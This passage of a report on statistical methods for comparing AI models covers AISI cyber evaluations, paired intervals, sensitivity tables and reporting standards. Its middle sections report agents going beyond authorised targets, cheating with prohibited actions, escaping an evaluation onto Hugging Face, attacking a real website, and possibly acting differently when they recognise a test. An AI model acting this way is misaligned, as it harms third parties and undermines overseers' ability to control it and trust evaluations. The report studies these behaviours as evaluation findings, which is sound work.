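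A later AISI test shows that a few runs are enough to distinguish two models when one always succeeds and the other always fails. In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur reports results on Zero Energy, a more strongly defended range. GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 runs, GPT-6 Astra completed all 11 that an infrastructure fault did not interrupt, and Sol completed none. Compared with GPT-6 Astra's 11 successes in 11 runs, just two failed runs by Sol would give p = 0.013.

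When every run succeeds, time and cost can still reveal a difference between models. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra both succeeded in every run, though their true success rates could be as low as about 78% and 76%, respectively. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median time of 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra.

### Two tests that rank the same models in opposite order

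OpenAI also tested Astra and Sol for unsanctioned behaviour, and its launch page for Astra ranks them in the opposite order from AISI. The test measures whether a model goes beyond its authorised targets when a task is difficult or impossible. Without the safeguards used in OpenAI's products, Sol went beyond its targets in 48% of cases and Astra in 0%. A gap this wide would be statistically significant even with only a dozen runs per model.

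Chance is therefore a poor explanation for either result. The tests measure related but different behaviours in different situations. OpenAI designed its test using lessons from a July incident in which its agents broke out of an internal evaluation and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. AISI usually started its scenarios in the middle of a long task, with a summary of the earlier work instead of the full record. A model could have learned to stay within its scope in one situation and still go beyond it in the other.

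Neither result shows which model is generally more likely to exceed its authority. A company that wants to use one of them for long security tasks would learn more from new scenarios based on its own work than from more runs of either test.

### Runs in which an agent cheats

AISI also counts how often models cheat in its cyber evaluations by taking an out-of-scope or explicitly prohibited action to achieve the task's goal. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), Sol attempted this in 12.6% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. This 4.8-point gap is about the same as the one between A and B. It would be statistically significant with about 300 independent runs per model, but detecting a true gap of this size with 80% power would take about 620 per model. Repeated runs of the same task would add less information than independent runs, because some tasks probably offer more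 opportunities to cheat than others.

The capability score also depends on how cheating is counted. Suppose that Sol and Mythos Preview each solved 60% of the tasks honestly and that every attempt to cheat reached the goal. They would tie at 60% if cheating counted as a failure, but Sol would lead 72.6% to 67.8% if it counted as a success. Running more tasks would make each of these results more precise, but would not show which scoring rule is right.

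One organisation's choice of rule can affect much of the public evidence. Costa audited 71 quantitative measurements of AI progress and found that 52 came from METR's task-length benchmark. These results share tasks and scoring methods, so a problem with either could bias many of them in the same direction. Costa therefore warns against treating them as independent replications.

### Differences described in words

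Developers and institutes often summarise a comparison with a word such as "significantly" or "similarly". In its system card, OpenAI writes that Astra is "significantly less likely" than Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions in browsing and office settings. Readers may take this to mean a large difference, a statistically significant one, or both. In the simulated office work described at the start, the gap between the two models was about 15 points without a written policy on when to ask the user and 5 points with one. Detecting the larger gap with 80% power takes about 60 independent cases per model, and detecting the smaller one takes about 320, so a sample large enough to justify "significantly" without the policy may be too small to justify it with the policy.

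On cyber capability, OpenAI reports that Astra exploited software flaws at "much higher" rates than Sol on an internal benchmark with 20 items. If each model tries each item once, the exact McNemar test requires at least six discordant items (items that only one model solves) for a significant result, so the gap has to be at least 30 points. A gap of 25 points could be due to chance, though "much higher" may well describe a gap of 30 points or more.

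OpenAI built this benchmark from recently disclosed flaws because it was concerned about contamination, where a model has seen the test material during training. Contamination can make a newer model look better than its predecessor if the newer model's training data include more of an old test. Replacing the items reduces this bias but leaves a shorter test with more random error. This can be worthwhile when comparing two models, because a confidence interval can show the random error but not the contamination.

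In its work on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, AISI says that one such model performs similarly to Claude Opus 4.6 on short cyber tasks and to the older Opus 4.5 on cyber ranges. This is a claim of equivalence, so it needs a margin. AISI concludes from the release dates that the open model is 4 to 7 months behind the frontier. The 4 and the 7 come from different types of test, so they are not the ends of a confidence interval. AISI also says that the lag used to be 6 to 10 months. The two estimates overlap, so they don't show by themselves that the gap has narrowed. It may well have, but an interval for the change in the lag would be better evidence.

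A claim that one model is better than another is easier to support than a claim that they are equivalent, because it requires an interval for the difference that excludes zero but no equivalence margin. AISI and CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, made such a claim when they jointly concluded that the open-weight model Kimi K3 "trails" the leading closed US models on cyber capability. Costa notes that CAISI has also combined item response theory with fixed harnesses, token budgets and cost measurements. This makes it less likely that a difference between models comes from one having more resources, although it can't correct for flaws in the tasks.

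### When a system recognises the test

A model that notices it is in a test may behave better than it would with a real user, because it expects someone to check its actions, or worse, because it believes that no real person can be harmed. AISI calls this the main limitation of its Astra results, because the model may have spotted signs that its environment was simulated. In the incident on the live internet, AISI found mixed evidence on whether the agents knew that their actions were real.

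If two systems recognise tests at different rates, this bias can produce a gap between equally safe systems. Suppose that A and B would both help with 12% of harmful requests from real users, but refuse every request that they recognise as a test. If A recognises half of the 150 requests and B recognises a sixth, their expected failure rates are

A: 12% × (1 − 1/2) = 6%, and B: 12% × (1 − 1/6) = 10%.

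In the running example, a larger test would confirm the 4-point gap in failure rates with great precision, even though users would face the same risk from both systems.

Evaluators can search a model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test, and compare failure rates with and without them. But the requests that make a model suspicious may differ in other ways, such as being more obviously harmful, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of recognition. A model may also recognise a test without writing that it has. OpenAI stresses the need for auditing methods that go beyond reading a model's reasoning. Making the tests more realistic addresses the cause of the suspicion, and evaluators could check whether the gap between two models changes as realism increases.

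### Misconfigured tests

In some of the 122 live-internet runs, a faulty prompt made the task appear impossible to solve within its intended scope. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks encourage rule-breaking, although some agents broke the rules even when they had the instructions they needed. If Mythos 5 received the faulty prompt more often than Sol, part of the 18-point gap comes from the prompt. Comparing only the runs with correct prompts would remove this bias but leave a smaller sample.

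A fault that affects every run equally does less harm to a comparison between models than to a claim about one model. In Zero Energy, a configuration error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended, so the results can't show how often Astra would succeed from the planned starting point. Sol failed under the same configuration, so the error doesn't explain the difference between the two models unless only Astra noticed the extra access. AISI plans to test both starting positions in the next version.

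An evaluation by Irregular, a security company that tests models for OpenAI and other laboratories, shows how a fault in a test can cause a model to fail. Irregular told the models that they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up connected them to it. A fictional target happened to have the same name as a real website, and an OpenAI model attacked the real site, apparently believing it was part of the exercise. If the model had attacked the real site in several runs for this reason, those failures would have had the same cause, and counting them as independent would have overstated the evidence against the model.

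The same test setup can also affect models differently. In AISI's supply-chain test, Astra often asked for permission before an attack and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as approval. Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked, so the reply could influence only Astra. If a person had been there to refuse, Astra's 29.2% rate might have been considerably lower, and the other two rates would probably have stayed the same. AISI could test this by repeating the scenarios with an automated reply that refuses permission.

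### Unequal safeguards and budgets

AISI switched off the cyber safeguards in its Astra test to see the full range of the model's behaviour, and says the safeguards would probably have blocked much of it. That makes sense for studying the models, but users receive a model with its safeguards. Suppose Astra's safeguards stopped 90% of the completed attacks and Sol's stopped only 50%. Astra's rate would fall from 29.2% to 2.9% and Sol's from 6.3% to 3.2%, which would reverse their order. If testers switch off the safeguards for only one of two systems, the gap reflects both the models and the safeguards, and more runs can't separate the two effects.

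Token budgets cause a similar problem even when every model has the same limit. AISI finds that recent models benefit disproportionately from larger budgets, so a low limit can understate the gap between new and old models. Testing each model at several budgets shows whether the gap grows. If evaluators can test only one budget, the one that users or attackers are likely to have gives the most relevant comparison.

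## Audits of reporting, and how to state the uncertainty

Readers can redo AISI's comparisons when it publishes run counts, but audits suggest that many evaluations offer little more than bare percentages.

### What the audits found

Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, examined how researchers report tests of bias in hiring software. They checked 28 reports of results, from the 22 studies in a 2025 survey of the field, for any measure of variability. Twenty-one (75%) gave only point estimates, four gave a measure of variability for every result, and three gave one for some results. Three of the seven reports that gave a measure used confidence intervals.

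The audit covered so few reports that its result also needs an error bar. If the reports are independent, the 95% interval for the share that give only point estimates is 57% to 87%. Frontier developers may also report uncertainty better or worse than researchers who study hiring.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) covers about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the record lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test, such as the temperature or the prompt. The researchers worked from databases that other people had compiled, which may have omitted some settings that the original publications reported.

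Only 1.8% of the model-benchmark pairs had results from more than one party. When several organisations reported the same metric, their results differed by more than 5% in 51.9% of cases. Differences in set-up may explain much of this, and an interval that reflects only the choice of items doesn't account for those differences.

Costa's audit of 62 AI systems, with evidence up to 12 August 2026, found gaps that rule out some comparisons. The record contained METR's task-length measurements for 26 closed systems and none of the 35 open-weight ones. Only seven systems had both a METR measurement and an estimate of the computing power used in training. Only 6 of 71 quantitative results came from peer-reviewed publications. Costa chose the systems for a forecasting project and warns that they are not a complete catalogue.

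Neither Wilson and colleagues nor Costa counted how many frontier safety reports include intervals, and Reuel and colleagues don't give a count in their main findings. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) write in *STREAM (ChemBio)* that many companies frequently leave out key figures, but don't say how many.

### What the standards ask for

STREAM is a reporting standard for tests of whether a model has dangerous chemical or biological capabilities. McCaslin and colleagues developed it with advice from 23 experts in government, universities, civil society and AI companies. For each criterion, a report can meet a minimum or earn full credit. To meet the minimum for uncertainty, a report must give "an appropriate measure of statistical uncertainty" with each summary score, such as a standard error or a confidence interval with its level. For full credit, it must also state the number of runs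 per model and give the uncertainty in text, a table or a clearly labelled graph.

STREAM asks for an interval on each score, partly to help readers compare results, but it doesn't ask for one on the difference between two scores. In its own example table, an invented system scores 47.3% (42.1 to 52.5) in the standard test and 52.6% (47.9 to 57.3) with additional scaffolding, and the gain of 5.3 points is listed without an interval. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the interval for the gain runs from −1.7 to 12.3 points, so chance could explain it.

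NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) introduces the first public draft of AI 800-2, voluntary guidance for people who test language models. NIST took comments until 31 March 2026, and the International Network still cited the draft in July. According to Princeton University's comment, the draft lists two sources of variation, the answers a model happens to give and the items that happen to be in the test. The draft also states that prompt formats and task environments "may introduce random or systematic variations" that the analysis does not cover, and it suggests that evaluators consider publishing item-level results. The passages quoted in the comment include no request for an interval on the difference between two scores, but readers could calculate one from item-level results.

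The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science wants results to come with "standard errors, confidence intervals, or credible intervals". Its guidance gives no specific advice on differences between scores and doesn't cover how to interpret results. Evaluation Cards uses a looser format and accepts partly completed records. It flags missing settings, incomplete documentation, the source of each result and obstacles to comparison, but none of these flags expresses uncertainty as an interval.

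*SafeLLM4SE* (Ortin, 2026), a stricter proposal for software engineering, requires a confidence interval for every main performance measure and recommends a statistical test and an effect size for comparisons.

None of these documents binds anyone who hasn't chosen to follow it. Amironesei and Dunietz (2026) explain in *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* that even the word "shall" in a NIST draft can be voluntary, because it marks what an organisation must do before claiming to conform. Their draft covers only a model's architecture and parameters, so documentation that follows it could omit a filter that makes one system safer than another.

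The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has more legal weight. Signing is voluntary, but signatories use the code to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is binding law. The code's Safety and Security chapter is for developers of the most capable models. According to the International Network, an appendix to that chapter requires evaluations to demonstrate "internal validity, external validity, and reproducibility". A regulator could argue that a comparison without an interval on the difference doesn't meet this requirement, but the quoted wording doesn't explicitly require one.

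### Error bars on each score

The most common format gives each system its own interval. The Wilson intervals are 3.2 to 11.0% for A and 6.2 to 15.8% for B. They overlap, but that doesn't establish whether the gap is significant. Significance also depends on how many failures A and B had in common, which doesn't affect either interval.

Waiting until the error bars separate, as Hariri and colleagues advise, is too strict when the bars show 95% intervals, because two independent intervals of equal width that just touch already give a p of about 0.006. If the bars show one standard error instead, two that just touch give p = 0.16, so a visible gap between them can easily be due to chance.

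Many readers overstate the certainty of a result, and they can also confuse a system's consistency with the precision of its average. In one of Ortin's invented examples, a model's success rate has a standard deviation of 34 points across 100 runs, but the 95% interval for its average is only 13 points wide. A reader who mistook that interval for the usual spread of results would think the model much more consistent than it is. A label such as "95% interval for the average" prevents this mistake better than an unexplained ±.

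### An interval on the difference, or a probability

An interval on the difference, such as the Bonett-Price interval of −1.2 to 9.1 points for B minus A, gives most readers the information they want. Some readers will still check only whether it includes zero, but stating both ends in words makes that less likely.

A probability that one system is safer is easier to understand, but readers could take a high probability to mean a large difference. The paired calculation with a flat prior gives a 94% probability that A is safer. Under the same prior, the probability that B's failure rate is at least 2 points higher than A's is about 77%, and the probability that it is at least 5 points higher is about 33%. Reporting two or three such probabilities gives readers a much better idea of the size of the gap.

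If B is a small update of A, a normal prior on the difference between them, centred on zero with a standard deviation of 2 points, would lower the probability that A is safer from 94% to 84%. A report that gives such a probability should state the prior and show at least one alternative.

### A sensitivity table

Neither format accounts for a biased judge or an unusual harness. A sensitivity table repeats the comparison under different assumptions. In the table below, each row after the first changes one assumption. The rows about the judge treat its error rates as known exactly.

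| Assumption | B minus A | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Independent requests, judge always right, one harness | 4.0 points | −0.9 to 8.9 |
| Judge has 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity on both systems | 4.5 points | −1.0 to 10.1 |
| Same sensitivity, but judge wrongly flags 2% of A's acceptable responses and 6.2% of B's | 0.0 points | −5.7 to 5.7 |
| 30 basic requests in five versions each, with ρ = 0.5 | 4.0 points | −4.4 to 12.4 |
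| Claim extends to other harnesses, which change the gap with a standard deviation of 5 points | 4.0 points | −6.9 to 14.9 |

The 5 points in the last row come from Messing's analysis of a capability test, so they are only a placeholder for a safety test. Real results from a second judge and a second harness are better than assumed values and can go in the same kind of table.

Readers may count how many rows support each conclusion, or pick the row that suits them. Testers can discourage this by naming the main analysis before they run the test and saying how plausible each alternative is. The third row matters most here because it removes the gap, and blind grading of the 24 flagged responses would test it.

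### A checklist

| What to report | Why |
|---|---|
| The claim, the main analysis and any margin, with the date when the testers fixed them | Testers who have seen the results can pick whichever analysis favours their system. |
| Each system's exact version, settings, safeguards, harness and budget | Different safeguards or token limits can reverse the order of two systems. |
| The source of the items and how the testers selected them | A set of one system's past failures makes that system look worse. |
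| The number of items, of basic requests behind them, and of tries per item | 150 related requests may contain no more information than 50 independent ones. |
| The number of items that both systems failed, only A failed, only B failed, and neither failed | Readers can't work out the paired interval from two failure rates. |
| The interval on the difference, with its level, its method and the kinds of noise it covers | An unexplained ± could be a standard deviation, a standard error or a 95% interval. |
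| The judge's error rates on each system, and the number of human labels behind them | More false alarms on one system can create a gap. |
| Unfinished and excluded runs for each system | Leaving them out can hide failures. |
| Every variant and category tested | The best of ten prompts will usually look safer than it is. |
| Any signs that a system recognised the test | Its behaviour with real users may be different. |

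The first entry requires a decision before testing starts. The International Network's definition of preregistration includes not only a dated plan but also approval of a draft report before testers set up the model. Under STREAM, developers should state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability. Similarly, a developer comparing two systems would state which interval would lead it to choose one of them.

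If the requests are unrelated and the testers chose a 2-point margin beforehand, a report on A and B that follows the checklist could read as follows.

> Systems A and B each answered the same 150 unrelated harmful requests once, in the same harness and with their public safeguards on. A failed by giving harmful help on 9 requests (6.0%), and B on 15 (10.0%). Both systems failed on 5 requests, only A on 4, only B on 10, and neither on 131. B's failure rate was 4.0 percentage points higher (paired 95% Bonett-Price interval −1.2 to 9.1, exact McNemar p = 0.18). Before the test, the testers decided to accept B as no worse than A only if the whole interval lay below 2 points, which it does not. The results favour A but are also compatible with equal failure rates. The interval covers the choice of requests and the randomness of the answers, but not other harnesses or errors by the judge, whose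 accuracy on each system is unknown. If the judge wrongly flagged about 4 percentage points more of B's acceptable responses than of A's, this alone would explain the gap.

A table beside the paragraph would describe the versions, settings and item selection. Even a press release has room for the sentence, "A gave harmful help less often than B, but the test was too short to show that A is safer."

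### Cost

Testers who already have item-level results can calculate a confidence interval for the difference in scores with almost no extra work. Adding items, human labels or harnesses is expensive. Ortin suggests limiting the expense of repeated runs by starting with a minimum number and continuing until the confidence interval is narrow enough or the budget runs out.

A safety team could apply the same rule to new items, but it should set a target width for the interval around the gap between the systems. If it instead stopped when each system's own interval was 10 points wide, it would need only about 95 requests for A and 140 for B, but the interval for the gap would still be about 10 points wide or more. Narrowing that interval to 5 points would take about 560 shared requests. Stopping as soon as the difference became significant would greatly increase the chance of a false alarm.

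Amironesei and Dunietz note that paperwork can also delay a release, although good records can save time later. Reuel and colleagues are more sceptical of forms because evaluators have rarely adopted this kind of documentation. They extract information from existing records wherever possible. Software could similarly fill in most of the checklist by calculating the four counts and the interval from each test's logs.

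### Dangerous items

Some developers can't publish their test items without helping people who want to misuse a model. Amironesei and Dunietz point out that even evaluation results can be useful to malicious actors. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers leave sensitive details out of the public report, give them to an independent third party such as a government AI safety institute, and include a statement from that party in the report.

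Keeping the requests secret is rarely a reason to leave out the uncertainty, because a developer can publish the four counts for A and B without disclosing what anyone asked. It can usually also publish a file that lists a random code for each item, a code for its family of related items, and each system's result. Readers can recalculate the clustered interval from that file. If the item-level results are too sensitive to publish, the third party can check the calculation and confirm the interval. Readers would still have to trust the third party's judgment on whether the items were realistic and fair to both systems.

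### False precision

A narrow interval can make a result look more certain than it is if it covers only one kind of error. Wilson and colleagues show this with a language model that ranked equally qualified job candidates. They compared how often white men and Black men reached the top 50 by dividing the lower selection rate by the higher one. Under a common rule, a ratio below 0.8 counts as discriminatory, and 55.4% of the rankings fell below it, with a 95% interval from 54.1 to 56.7%. With a threshold of 0.67, which is also in use, the share was 20.7% (19.7 to 21.8%). Changing the threshold therefore moved the share by 34.7 percentage points, more than ten times the width of either interval.

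Wilson and colleagues suggest that an assessor could report a range from 19.7 to 56.7%. Reporting this range is more honest than reporting either narrow interval alone, but it isn't a 95% interval, and a third threshold could give a result outside it. They also recommend saying how strong the evidence for an estimate is. They cite some agreement among risk researchers that readers find probabilities more informative and trustworthy with such a statement. Their proposed report card still needs testing with readers.

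An interval can also leave out item noise. In STREAM's example, the score has a standard deviation of 8.2 points and comes from ten runs of the whole test. Dividing 8.2 by √10 gives a standard error of 2.6 points, and twice that is the published margin of 5.2. The interval seems to cover only the variation between runs, so it would be too narrow for a claim about other questions of the same kind. Labelling it "variation between runs on these items" would prevent readers from using it for such a claim.

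These problems are a reason to label intervals carefully and add a sensitivity table, but not to report percentages without intervals. Even an interval that omits some sources of error can show that a test is too small, as it does for A and B. When an interval for item noise is narrow and excludes zero, a second judge or harness will often be a better use of the remaining budget than more items.
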